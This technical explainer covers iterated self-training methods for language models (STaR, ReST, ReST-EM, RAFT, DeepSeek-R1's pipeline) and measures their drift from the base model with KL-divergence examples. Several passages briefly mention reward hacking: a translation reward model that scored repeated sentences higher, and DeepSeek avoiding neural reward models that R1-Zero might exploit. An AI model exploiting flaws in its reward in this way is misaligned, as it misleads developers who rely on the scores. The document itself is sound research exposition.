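# Iterated self-training of language models and drift from the pretrained model

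## What is an iterated self-training loop, and what ties a model to its pretraining?

Iterated self-training is a family of methods for improving a language model by training on text the model has produced. In each round, the model generates many outputs, a filter keeps some of them, and developers train the next model on those. The new model then generates the outputs for the next round. The methods go by several names, including expert iteration, STaR, ReST and rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Developers use them most for mathematics, programming and other work where a computer can check the result.

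Given a prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over all possible outputs, where an output is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words). The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Sampling from the model means drawing an output at random according to these probabilities, and a setting called temperature makes the draws more or less varied. The same prompt can therefore produce different outputs, and training changes how likely each one is.

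Pretraining adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, to make a huge body of mostly human text as probable as possible. The result is the base model. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. In self-training, the model generates these examples, rather than people writing them as in ordinary fine-tuning. The new information comes from the filter, the rule for choosing which sampled outputs go into training. A filter can be a check against a known answer, a suite of software tests, a person's choice, or a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict what people prefer.

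### One round on one sum

Suppose the base model answers the prompt 47 + 38 correctly a quarter of the time. Developers sample eight outputs, each with some working followed by an answer. Two end in 85 and the rest in 75, 84, 715 and so on. The filter compares each final answer with the known sum and discards the six wrong ones. Training then makes the two remaining outputs more probable. It also changes how the model answers other sums, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. If the new model gets 47 + 38 right half the time, about four of the next eight samples will pass the filter. The share of outputs that pass is called the acceptance rate, which in this example rises from a quarter to a half.

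Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, ran this loop on addition with GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, the model wrote out its column-by-column working, and the filter checked only the final sum. The loop needs some correct answers to start from, but GPT-J initially got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. So for each problem the model failed, the researchers showed it the correct answer, had it produce working that led there, and deleted the hint before training. Accuracy on two-digit sums was 32% after one round, and overall accuracy was 89.5% after 16 rounds. Without the hints, the model stayed poor at sums of a given length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, never began to improve.

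A reward model can replace the answer check. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a version that samples several outputs for each prompt, scores them all, and fine-tunes the model on the top scorer for each prompt or the top scorers overall. Without the fine-tuning step, this is best-of-N sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of N outputs at inference time and leaves the model unchanged.

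*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) derives the target distribution that a perfect round of training would produce. Each output's probability under the old model is multiplied by 1 if the filter accepts the output and by 0 if it rejects it, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the 25% of outputs for 47 + 38 that are correct consist of 20% that carry the one properly and 5% that make a mistake in the working but reach 85 by luck. After a perfect round, wrong answers have probability zero, proper carrying has 80% and luck has 20%. The ratio of proper carrying to luck is still four to one, because the filter removes outputs but the proportions among the remaining ones come from the old model. This is the main sense in which pretraining can persist through a round of filtering. Real training only approximates the target, and the approximation errors are one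 source of drift.

### Measuring distance from the base model

Drift here means the change in a model's output distribution relative to the base model, summed over all rounds so far. The usual measure is KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over outputs y,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) ),

which is the average, over outputs drawn from P, of how much more probable P makes them than Q does. It is zero when the two are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

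Two outcomes are enough to see how it behaves. Let the base model be right on our sum 25% of the time and wrong 75%, and let the trained model be right 90% of the time and wrong 10%. Then

- KL(trained‖base) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.25) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.75) ≈ 0.95 nats
- KL(base‖trained) = 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.9) + 0.75 · ln(0.75/0.1) ≈ 1.19 nats

This small gap becomes infinite if the trained model is always right. The first quantity is then ln 4, about 1.39 nats, but the second is infinite because the base model often produces outputs that the trained model never does.

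A KL figure for drift is hard to interpret without the order of the two models, because the average is taken over outputs from the first. KL(trained‖base) is large when the trained model often produces outputs that the base model would rarely produce, but it is affected little by base-model outputs that the trained model no longer produces. KL(base‖trained) is large when common outputs of the base model have become rare. Lambert notes that penalties in training generally use the first order, which practitioners call reverse KL. This order is also convenient to estimate, by sampling from the model in training and comparing the log-probabilities that the two models assign to each sample.

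A KL divergence figure is just as hard to interpret without knowing which prompts it was measured on. KL divergence applies to one prompt at a time, and a reported figure averages over a set of them, usually the prompts used in training. That average doesn't measure drift on other prompts. Fine-tuning on arithmetic changes weights that the model also uses for translation and legal advice, and the model may drift far on arithmetic but little elsewhere, or the reverse. Singh and colleagues saw a hint of this when they compared two ways of running their loop on programming problems. The two versions did about equally well on the kind of problem they had trained on, but one did substantially better on HumanEval, a separate programming test. The comparison used test scores rather than divergences, but scores on the training task alone would not have shown the difference.

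Prompts outside the training set introduce distribution shift, a difference between the distribution of inputs in training and in use. Lambert describes experiments by Chu and colleagues (2025) that create such shifts on purpose. In one, the model combines four playing cards to make 24; face cards count as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another, a navigation task, the directions change from compass points to left and right. Fine-tuning on fixed examples cut per-step accuracy under the new directions from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own scored attempts, raised it from 80.8% to 91.8%. Training on the same task can therefore have very different effects on other prompts, depending on the training method. A self-training loop also adds its own shift, since each round's training outputs come from a model that earlier rounds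 have changed.

### Where the base model enters the loop

An anchor is anything that keeps a trained model's outputs close to the base model's. The four kinds of anchor act through the starting weights, the sampler, a penalty for moving away from the base model, and retained data. A loop may use several of them or none.

Each round of training can start from the base model or from the previous round's model. Zelikman and colleagues restart from the base model each time to avoid overfitting, and Singh and colleagues do the same, explicitly to minimize drift. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, instead continue from the previous model. Restarting only partly ties the model to its pretraining, because the training data still come from the latest model and can carry over changes from earlier rounds.

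The choice of sampler is therefore a separate question. The base model writes the outputs in the first round, and the newest model normally writes them after that. Developers could keep sampling from the base model, though this amounts to one big round. When Singh and colleagues tried this on competition mathematics, a single round with three times as many solutions from the base model reached 40.3%, against 41.9% after three ordinary rounds, so updating the sampler helped a little in that case. A milder option is to keep the original worked examples in the sampler's prompt. Zelikman and colleagues found that this seemed to dramatically reduce "drift", by which they meant that later reasoning looked less and less like those examples. They were describing style and did not measure a divergence.

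A penalty acts on the training objective itself. Reinforcement learning on its own maximizes the average reward, meaning the score an output gets. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyze the common variant that maximizes

average reward − β · KL(trained‖base),

where β sets the price of moving away. The best possible model under this objective gives each output a probability proportional to its base-model probability times exp(reward/β). In Bayesian terms the base model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. Go back to the sum, with reward 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.25. Proper carrying ends up at about 76%, luck at 19% and wrong answers at 5%, so the four-to-one ratio survives. Now remove the penalty. Every mixture of the two passing methods earns full reward, including one that relies on luck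 every time, and nothing in the objective favors the base model's proportions. Korbak and colleagues call the general problem distribution collapse: the unpenalized optimum puts all its probability on the highest-reward outputs, and if there is only one such output, the ideal model produces nothing else.

Their analysis uses the pretrained model as the reference. Lambert says that in practice the reference is most often a model that has already been instruction-tuned (fine-tuned to follow requests), and that it can be an earlier checkpoint of the same run. Whether the reference is fixed or moving matters over many rounds, because a penalty measured only against the previous round's model limits the size of each step but does not directly limit total drift.

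Finally, the training data can tie a model to its pretraining. Gulcehre and colleagues keep their original dataset in the training mixture "to ensure that the policies do not diverge" ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model). They worked on machine translation, so the retained data were human reference translations. These hold the model near human translation, but not necessarily near everything the base model could do. OpenAI's InstructGPT came closer to preserving those broader abilities. Lambert recounts that its developers mixed ordinary next-token training on pretraining documents into reinforcement learning to repair losses on public language benchmarks.

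### From board games to self-written problems

The loop is older than its use on language models. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration for the board game Hex. A slow tree search, the expert, found strong moves, and a fast neural network, the apprentice, learned to imitate them. The network then guided the next search, which found stronger moves. Training started from scratch, so there was no pretrained network to drift from. The final player beat MoHex 1.0, a former Olympiad champion program. STaR (2022) was inspired by expert iteration and used sampling and an answer check in place of tree search. ReST (2023) used a reward model as the filter, with a threshold that rises as training proceeds.

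In more recent loops the model also writes the problems, so the prompts can drift along with the outputs. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) trace the development from STaR to Absolute Zero and R-Zero, which start from a base model and use no human-written tasks. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), Absolute Zero gets its training signal by running code to check its solutions, while Agent0, which adds tool use, trains on the answer that the majority of its own samples give. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses self-generated problems to train agents that search for information.

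### Two worries

Errors may compound over repeated rounds of self-training. A filter that checks answers will pass bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, and the next model will train on that reasoning and produce more of it. How often this happens depends on the task. A slip in written-out addition nearly always makes the sum wrong, but on a multiple-choice test with five options, which Zelikman and colleagues also used, blind guessing passes a fifth of the time. Even in arithmetic, they found that sampling at higher temperatures produced more outputs that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. After training on these outputs, the model's working became meaningless and progress stalled. Chen and colleagues describe a worse case, the self-confirming loop, in which the model also judges its own outputs and reinforces the mistakes it is most confident in. Research on model collapse,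 the degradation of models trained repeatedly on model-made data, adds to the concern. However, a sound external check removes every error it can detect in each round, so only the errors it cannot detect can build up.

The other worry is that the pretrained model stops constraining what training selects. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) draws on the result of Korbak and colleagues to ask when a fine-tuned model still amounts to its pretrained model updated on some evidence. The update is modest under a strong KL penalty and infinite without one, as though the reward were absolute truth. Some arguments about how trained models will behave depend on the update being modest, but developers have been moving away from the penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large language model for programming and agent work, describes dropping the KL term from reasoning training "to accelerate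 RL improvement". In the course lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert sees the same trend across agent training, where developers are dropping the penalty for leaving the reference model and now guard against a gap between the model in training and the slightly different version that generates its samples. Closing that gap keeps training stable but doesn't tie the model to its pretraining. Lambert also points to evidence that, even without a penalty, reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to find solutions near the model's starting point.

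A model can improve through self-training without staying close to a pretrained model. The Hex player, for example, had no pretraining and still improved. A language model could likewise get better at every task its filter can check while the rest of its behavior resembles the base model's less and less, and measuring its accuracy on those tasks would not reveal the drift.

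## What does each method carry from one round to the next?

After a round of self-training, developers have new weights and a set of examples that passed the filter. They can keep either, both or neither for the next round. If they continue from the new weights, the next model inherits every change from training, including changes to behavior that the filter didn't check. If they restart from the base model, the next model inherits only what shows up in the text its predecessor wrote. The methods have confusingly similar names but differ in what they keep and in how faithfully the saved text reflects the model that produced it.

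### Expert iteration: search in place of a filter

In each round of expert iteration, the Hex network plays against itself to produce board positions. A tree search then evaluates each position by simulating thousands of continuations, and a network learns to predict the search's results. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on only the move the search selected and another on the share of simulations that went through each possible move, which gave nearly equal moves similar targets. Both networks predicted the search's top move about equally well, but the one trained on the shares played about 50 Elo points better, which corresponds to scoring roughly 57% against the other.

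The trained network steers the next search through a bonus added to each move's score:

bonus = 100 · (network's probability for the move) / (visits to the move + 1)

The bonus shrinks as the search visits a move more often, so the search depends mostly on the network at first and on the simulated results later. It can therefore settle on a move to which the network gave a low probability, whereas a filter can only keep outputs that the model sampled. This lets expert iteration move away from its starting point faster than the language-model methods below.

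The basic version uses what this report calls restart and replace: the researchers train a new network from scratch each round, using only the latest search results. Their online version accumulates results from all rounds, which reduces the amount of compute-intensive searching and allows more frequent updates. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, uses the same kind of tree search to improve its network.

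Search has since returned in language-model training. In *ReST-MCTS*, Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024) collect training examples with a tree search guided by scores for individual reasoning steps. They argue that plain filtering often keeps examples that have a correct final answer but a bad plan or bad intermediate reasoning.

### STaR: one attempt, then a hint

STaR replaces the search with a single attempt per problem. Zelikman and colleagues use greedy decoding, in which the model always emits its most probable next token, so there is no randomness. A problem that the model would solve in 40% of random samples therefore yields either one example or none. Any example includes only the greedy solution, and leaves out other ways the model might have reached the answer.

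Zelikman and colleagues relate their filter to the policy gradient, the basic update rule of reinforcement learning. To increase the average number of correct answers, that rule moves the weights in the direction

average over samples of [ 1 if correct, 0 if wrong ] · ∇ log p(output),

where the last factor is the change in weights that makes the output more probable. Wrong outputs contribute nothing, exactly as if a filter had deleted them. STaR departs from the rule by decoding greedily and by taking many training steps on one batch, though the samples go out of date as soon as the weights change.

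When STaR gives the model a hint on a problem it has failed, the prompt also includes worked examples of how to justify a known answer. In one, the question is where people put grapes just before checking out, "grocery cart" is marked as correct, and the reasoning supports that choice. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the final model trained on unaided reasoning for 78.2% of the questions and on hinted reasoning for another 8.5%. On grade-school word problems, hints added only about 0.5%.

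A model that already has the answer can write a justification that would never have led to it. Hinting would be equivalent to filtering, with less compute, if the hinted model wrote each argument exactly as often as the unhinted model does when it gets the answer right, but nothing ensures that real models do this. Singh and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that hints substantially increased the number of solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning, and they left hints out of their method.

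STaR restarts from the base model and replaces its training data every round. Later rounds still move the model further from the base weights because they train for longer. The default schedule begins with 40 training steps and increases the number by 20% each round, so the tenth round trains for about 206 steps.

### ReST: one batch, several thresholds

ReST starts with a model already trained on human translations rather than a general language model. Each round has a Grow step followed by several Improve steps. In the Grow step, Gulcehre and colleagues sample between 25 and 1,000 translations of each source sentence at temperature 0.8, and a reward model scores them. In the first Improve step, they discard translations that score below a threshold and fine-tune the model on the rest. In each later Improve step, they raise the threshold and fine-tune the model from the previous step. They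 draw the thresholds from the sequence 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the model from the last Improve step generates translations for the next round.

The researchers reuse a batch because sampling takes a lot of compute. But each higher threshold leaves fewer examples, and language models quickly overfit small datasets, so the researchers continue from the previous weights at a lower learning rate. The rising thresholds are therefore part of the reason for continuing from those weights, and this reason doesn't apply to a method with a simple right-or-wrong filter.

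ReST also keeps its human translations in the mixture, but the threshold applies to them too. If λ is the model's share of the data, a perfect Improve step at threshold τ would aim for

target ∝ [ (1 − λ) · human data + λ · model samples ] · (1 if reward > τ, otherwise 0).

For German to English, the researchers sampled 100 translations for every human one, and for their web dataset they sampled 1,000. With each example weighted equally, human translations make up about 1% of the first mixture and about 0.1% of the second before filtering. Unless the human translations pass the filter much more often than the sampled ones, they do little to limit drift.

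The filter is also not fully reliable. Gulcehre and colleagues ran hand-built tests on their reward model and found that repeating a sentence sometimes raised the score of its translation, regardless of the translation's quality. A high threshold selects for such errors as well as for quality. A single threshold can also leave difficult sentences with no examples, so the team tried keeping the top percentile for each sentence instead, with broadly similar results.

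### ReST-EM and its derivation

ReST-EM, from Singh and colleagues' *Beyond Human Data*, is simpler. It runs one training phase per batch, filters solutions by whether they are right or wrong, uses no human-written solutions in the training data, and restarts from the base model every round. "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical technique that fits a model to partly unobserved data by alternating between estimating the unobserved part and refitting the model.

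Let x be a prompt, y an output and p the model's distribution. Suppose each output counts as a success with a probability proportional to its reward r(x, y). The aim is to make success more likely:

log p(success | x) = log Σ p(y | x) · p(success | x, y)

The sum runs over every possible output, so nobody can compute it directly. But for any other distribution q over outputs, Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms) gives a lower bound:

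log p(success | x) ≥ [ average over q of log p(success | x, y) ] − KL(q‖p)

The expectation step holds the model fixed and chooses the q that makes the bound as high as possible. In round t, with current model pₜ, the answer is

q(y | x) ∝ r(x, y) · pₜ(y | x).

The expectation step sets the round's target distribution, q, to the reward times the current model's probability, rescaled to sum to one. The maximization step then holds q fixed and adjusts the model's distribution, p, to minimize KL(q‖p). This amounts to fine-tuning on sampled outputs weighted by their rewards. When rewards are 0 or 1, it is ordinary fine-tuning on the outputs that pass. Neither step can lower the bound, so an exact version of the procedure never makes the model worse at the task.

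With graded rewards, a round also changes the proportions among acceptable outputs. In the earlier example of 47 + 38, a right-or-wrong filter kept proper carrying (20% of outputs) and lucky answers (5%) at four to one. If a grader instead gives proper carrying a reward of 1 and lucky answers a reward of 0.5, multiplying each share by its reward gives 0.20 and 0.025. The target is then 89% proper carrying and 11% lucky answers, a ratio of eight to one.

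The KL term in the bound compares the target with pₜ, which is the base model only in the first round, so it doesn't anchor later rounds to the base model. The restart doesn't come from the derivation, since an exact maximization step would reach the same best model from any starting weights. The starting weights matter only because real training stops before reaching that model. Singh and colleagues, for example, end each round's training when reward on a validation set stops improving.

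The derivation also distinguishes this family from standard reinforcement learning, which keeps updating the model that generates its samples. ReST-EM keeps that model fixed for a whole round, so developers can generate one large batch and then train on it, which is easier with very large models.

### What the settings do to the target

Singh and colleagues sampled 32 solutions for each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 64 for each of 2,342 introductory programming problems. They used a temperature of 0.7 and top-K sampling, which restricted each token to the 40 most probable choices. They trained on at most 10 correct solutions per problem.

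These are sensible engineering choices, but they make the training data deviate from the formula. If the model gives one token in a solution 80% probability and another 20%, sampling at temperature 0.7 picks them about 88% and 12% of the time. A model that learns this perfectly starts the next round at 88% and 12%, and sampling sharpens the distribution again. Restarting from the base weights doesn't prevent this, because the training data is already sharpened.

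The cap of 10 examples per problem reduces the imbalance between easy and hard problems. If the model solves an easy problem in 30 of 32 attempts and a hard one in 3, the easy problem supplies ten times as many examples without the cap and a little over three times as many with it. If the 10 examples are picked at random, the mix of solution methods for the easy problem stays roughly the same.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and RAFT

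Removing near-duplicates does change the mix of solutions within a problem. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, introduced a one-round method called rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). They fine-tuned a model on human solutions to grade-school word problems, then used it to sample 100 solutions per problem at temperature 0.7. They discarded solutions with wrong answers or faulty calculations and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, so a list that appeared fifty times counts no more than one that appeared once. They then trained the original pretrained model on the human and sampled solutions together.

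Removing duplicates leaves few solutions. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's open model, produced 53.3 correct solutions per problem, of which only 5.25 were distinct. The 33-billion-parameter version produced 88.7 correct solutions but only 2.78 distinct ones, so the stronger sampler gave its successor less to learn from. Yuan and colleagues think the larger model had overfitted the training problems, and RFT brought it no gain over fine-tuning on the human solutions alone. Pooling the outputs of several models produced more variety and raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 41.7% to 49.3%. But the model is then no longer training only on its own outputs, and some of its drift is toward the other models.

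RAFT, or reward-ranked fine-tuning (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), samples K replies to each prompt, keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, fine-tunes the current model on the kept replies, and repeats with new prompts until the reward stops rising. Every prompt supplies exactly one example, even if all K replies are poor, whereas ReST's threshold might reject all of them. Because RAFT ranks the replies, it is insensitive to the scale of the rewards. The ideal model that Dong and colleagues define gives each prompt's highest-reward reply a probability of one, which is the distribution collapse described in the previous section.

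They offer an optional brake, which adjusts the score before ranking:

adjusted reward = reward − β · ln( current model's probability / initial model's probability )

With β = 0.1, a reply with a reward of 0.9 drops to an adjusted reward of about 0.69 if the current model makes it eight times as probable as the initial model did. A reply with a reward of 0.8 that is equally probable under both models stays at 0.8 and ranks higher. This penalty has a fixed reference, the initial model, unlike the KL term in ReST-EM's derivation. In the dialogue experiments, the initial model had already been fine-tuned on 112,000 replies that people preferred, so the penalty would keep the model near that version rather than near the pretrained model.

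The filter here was also far from perfect, since the reward model's ranking of paired replies matched the human choice about 75% of the time.

### Restarting while keeping old data

Methods that restart from the pretrained model each round usually also replace the previous round's data, but *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) restarts and accumulates correct solutions. It draws 16 samples per problem in each of three rounds, so the last model trains on text from three successive samplers as well as the original human data. The earlier samplers are closer to the base model, so their text should slow the drift somewhat. V-STaR also saves the wrong solutions and uses them to train a verifier that picks among the model's answers at test time. The verifier does not affect what the generator trains on, which depends only on answer checks and software tests.

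The table gives the settings from each method's main experiments, or the general rule if developers set the value themselves. Singh and colleagues' comparison matches the table on where STaR, ReST and ReST-EM start each round.

| Method | Starting weights each round | Training data | Samples per problem | Temperature | Most kept per problem | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration (Hex) | Restart, from scratch | Replace; the online version accumulates | One search per position | Not applicable | One target per position | None; tree search supplies the target |
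| STaR | Restart | Replace | 1, plus 1 with a hint after a failure | Greedy | 1 | Answer check |
| ReST | Continue | Replace samples, keep human data | 25 to 1,000 | 0.8 | No cap | Reward model with rising threshold |
| ReST-EM | Restart | Replace | 32 or 64 | 0.7, top-K 40 | 10 | Answer check or software tests |
| RFT | Pretrained model, one round only | Human data plus samples | 100 | 0.7 | One per distinct equation list | Answer and calculation check |
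| RAFT | Continue | Replace | K, adjustable | Adjustable | 1 | Highest reward among K |
| V-STaR | Restart | Accumulate, with human data | 16 | Above zero | No cap | Answer check or software tests |

### When the problems and the filter change too

The language-model methods in the table all use problems that people supplied, and their answer checks, software tests and reward models stay the same from round to round. Many newer loops drop one or both of these conditions. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, which Chen and colleagues treat as the first widely noticed example, the model that writes the answers also judges them. The reward in ReST-EM's formula then varies by round, and a change in how the model judges answers affects which ones the next round accepts. R-Zero generates its problems by training two copies of a base model, a Solver that learns to answer problems and a Challenger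 that learns to pose ones at the edge of the Solver's ability.

Changing the problems between rounds makes drift harder to measure, because KL figures computed on different prompts aren't comparable. Developers would need to measure KL on the same set of prompts after every round.

Google's *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) does both. It starts with only topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra". The model writes a problem, some reasoning and an answer, then has to reach the same answer twice more without seeing its earlier work, once from the original wording and once from a paraphrase. The method also samples several answers from the model in training and discards the problem if they all match the proposed answer, since the model has little left to learn from it.

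Both tests measure agreement, because there is no outside answer to check against. A mistake that the model makes nine times in ten can easily pass both tests, while one that it makes every time fails the second and does no harm.

The training step also differs from ordinary filtering. The model in training, called the student, answers the problem on its own. A teacher with nearly the same weights sees the problem, the saved reasoning and the proposed answer, and computes a probability for every possible next token at each point in the student's attempt. The student learns to match those probabilities. The teacher uses the self-written answer as a hint, and the student doesn't imitate it directly, so a bad answer need not make the student worse if the teacher's own knowledge outweighs it.

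Both sets of weights carry over between rounds, while the problems are new each time, with repeats of old ones removed. The teacher is a running average of the student:

new teacher = (1 − β) · old teacher + β · student

Here β is the speed at which the teacher follows the student, and the average covers roughly the last 1/β training steps. Sick and colleagues use this average to stabilize training against self-induced drift. It smooths out the effect of a bad batch, but over enough steps it will follow the student however far the student drifts. Their design includes an option that ties training more firmly to the initial model by having a frozen copy of that model write all the problems.

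Chen and colleagues call this kind of self-distillation the most closed training loop in routine use, since even the teaching signal comes from the model. Some of the methods they survey don't filter the model's outputs. One improves a model's programming by sampling from it at a chosen temperature, excluding improbable tokens, and then fine-tuning it on all the samples.

### Laboratory pipelines

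Large laboratories tend to combine filtering with reinforcement learning. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Lambert notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models follow the same recipe. DeepSeek first trained a precursor, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning directly on its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The reward came from fixed rules that checked the answer and the format. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek avoided neural reward models at this stage because R1-Zero might learn to exploit them over a long training run. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages.

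*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own report, lays out four further stages:

1. Fine-tuning on thousands of "cold-start" examples with a readable, conversational style of reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. Rejection sampling from the resulting model, followed by another fine-tuning on both reasoning and general data.
4. A second phase of reinforcement learning, for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

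The first stage restarts from DeepSeek-V3-Base, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes, so it doesn't keep R1-Zero's weights. Part of R1-Zero's way of reasoning still carries over as text, because some of the training examples came from R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, reports that human annotators had corrected those examples.

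The third stage resembles a very large round of ReST-EM. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct reasoning samples from the model trained with reinforcement learning. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, role-play and other general tasks, which it took from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data or generated with DeepSeek-V3. The general examples, a quarter of the data, anchor the model to a finished assistant rather than to the base model.

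Accounts of R1 disagree about which weights this third stage started from. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* says the fine-tuning continued from the second-stage model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* calls it a "re-start", which suggests a return to the base model. If DeepSeek continued from the second-stage model, the final model carries every weight change from the long reinforcement learning run, including side effects on tasks that nobody sampled. If it restarted from the base, only what was visible in the 800,000 examples could carry over from that run.

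*ReST-RL* (2025) combines reward filtering and reinforcement learning within a single round. The filter selects promising beginnings of solutions, mainly to programming problems, and the model writes new endings for them. The filter passes on these beginnings only as starting points, because reinforcement learning trains the model on the endings it has just written and not on the saved text.

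## How far does filtering move a model, and do the rounds add up?

How far self-training moves a model depends mostly on what the filter measures. If the filter only passes or fails outputs, the first round moves the model by an amount that depends on the acceptance rate, and later rounds change nothing. If the filter ranks outputs, the model moves further every round. Reinforcement learning with a moving reference also keeps moving the model, because the penalty in each round is measured from the model the previous round produced.

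These results assume exact training and unlimited samples, so the model matches each round's target distribution on every prompt. Under these conditions, it doesn't matter whether developers restart or continue. Real loops never meet these conditions, and their models keep moving for reasons the formulas leave out. But the exact cases separate movement caused by the filter from movement caused by imperfect training.

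### A pass/fail filter moves the model once

Take one prompt, and let a be the base model's acceptance rate on it. An exact round removes the failing outputs and raises the total probability of the passing ones from a to 1 without changing their proportions, so each becomes exactly 1/a times as probable. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio over the new model's outputs, and the ratio is the same for all of them:

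KL(filtered‖base) = ln(1/a)

Suppose the base model solves a problem by a standard route 8% of the time and by an odd but valid route 2% of the time, and is wrong the other 90%. The acceptance rate is 10%, so both routes become ten times as probable. The new model uses the standard route 80% of the time and the odd one 20%, and it is never wrong. It has drifted ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, from the base model. In the next round every output passes the filter, so training changes nothing, and the model stays at 80% and 20% in all later rounds.

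Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, point out that no other model that always passes is as close to the base model. This follows from an identity that holds for any distribution q containing only passing outputs:

KL(q‖base) = ln(1/a) + KL(q‖filtered)

The last term is zero only if q is the filtered base model. A model that always took the standard route would also never fail, but it would be ln(1/0.08) ≈ 2.53 nats from the base model. The extra 0.22 nats comes from dropping the odd route.

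*ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) derives that rejection sampling at acceptance rate a takes 1/a attempts on average to get one passing output, so the drift is the logarithm of that number. The drift is 4.61 nats on a problem that the base model solves once in a hundred attempts, and 13.8 nats on one that it solves once in a million. Hard prompts therefore dominate the average drift across prompts. If the base model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, perfect filtering moves it 0.11 nats on the first and 6.91 on the second.

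A stricter filter in a later round moves the model again. Applying two filters in a row has the same effect as applying one filter that requires both conditions. If half of the correct solutions in the example also pass a new style check, the total drift rises from ln 10 to ln 20, or 3.00 nats. Likewise, when a model is trained on its own samples, the rising thresholds in ReST move it no further than the highest threshold alone would.

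Kruszewski and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the filtered base model as its target in the limit where the penalty β shrinks to zero. In practice, the two kinds of training miss that target in different ways. Fine-tuning on passing outputs minimizes KL(target‖model), whereas penalized reinforcement learning minimizes KL(model‖target). With the 80/20 target, consider these two imperfect models:

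- A model that always takes the standard route is only 0.22 nats off by the measure that reinforcement learning minimizes, but infinitely far off by the fine-tuning measure.
- A model that still gets 10% of answers wrong and splits the rest four to one is only 0.11 nats off by the fine-tuning measure, but infinitely far off by the reinforcement-learning measure.

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) also concludes that reinforcement learning teaches a model to avoid failing responses but may make it lose some solutions. According to Kruszewski and colleagues, this is why reinforcement learning on checkable tasks tends to make models more accurate but less varied. The problem gets worse as β shrinks, because the reward then dominates the update.

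### Best-of-N compounds

A filter that keeps the highest-scoring of N samples always rejects the rest, however much the model has improved. As the model improves, the best of its new samples also gets better.

To see how far this goes, describe each output by u, the share of base-model samples that score no higher than it does. A median output has u = 0.5, and the top 1% of outputs have u above 0.99. If the scores are continuous, so that ties never occur, the base model's outputs fall evenly between u = 0 and u = 1. The best of n samples falls below a given u only if all n samples do, which happens with probability u^n. Differentiating this gives n · u^(n−1), the factor by which best-of-n changes the probability of outputs at rank u. The average of ln u over the selected outputs is −1/n, and so

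KL(best-of-n‖base) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Now train a model to match best-of-N exactly, and apply best-of-N to it again. One sample from this model falls below u with probability u^N, so all N samples do with probability u^(N·N). Two rounds of best-of-4 are therefore the same as one round of best-of-16 from the base model. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, give the general rule: M rounds of best-of-N equal one round of best-of-N^M. For N = 4 the figures are:

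| Rounds | Equivalent to best of | KL(trained‖base), nats | KL(base‖trained), nats | Half of the outputs match the base model's top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 16% |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | 12.2 | 4.2% |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | 58.8 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 1,016 | 0.07% |

By the usual measure, KL(trained‖base), drift eventually grows by nearly ln 4, or 1.39 nats, per round. The reverse, KL(base‖trained), more than quadruples each round. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives its formula, n − 1 − ln n. KL(base‖trained) is so much larger because it averages over the base model's ordinary outputs, which the trained model soon almost never produces. After three rounds, the chance that the trained model produces an output ranked in the lower half of the base model's outputs is 0.5^64, or about one in 18 billion billion.

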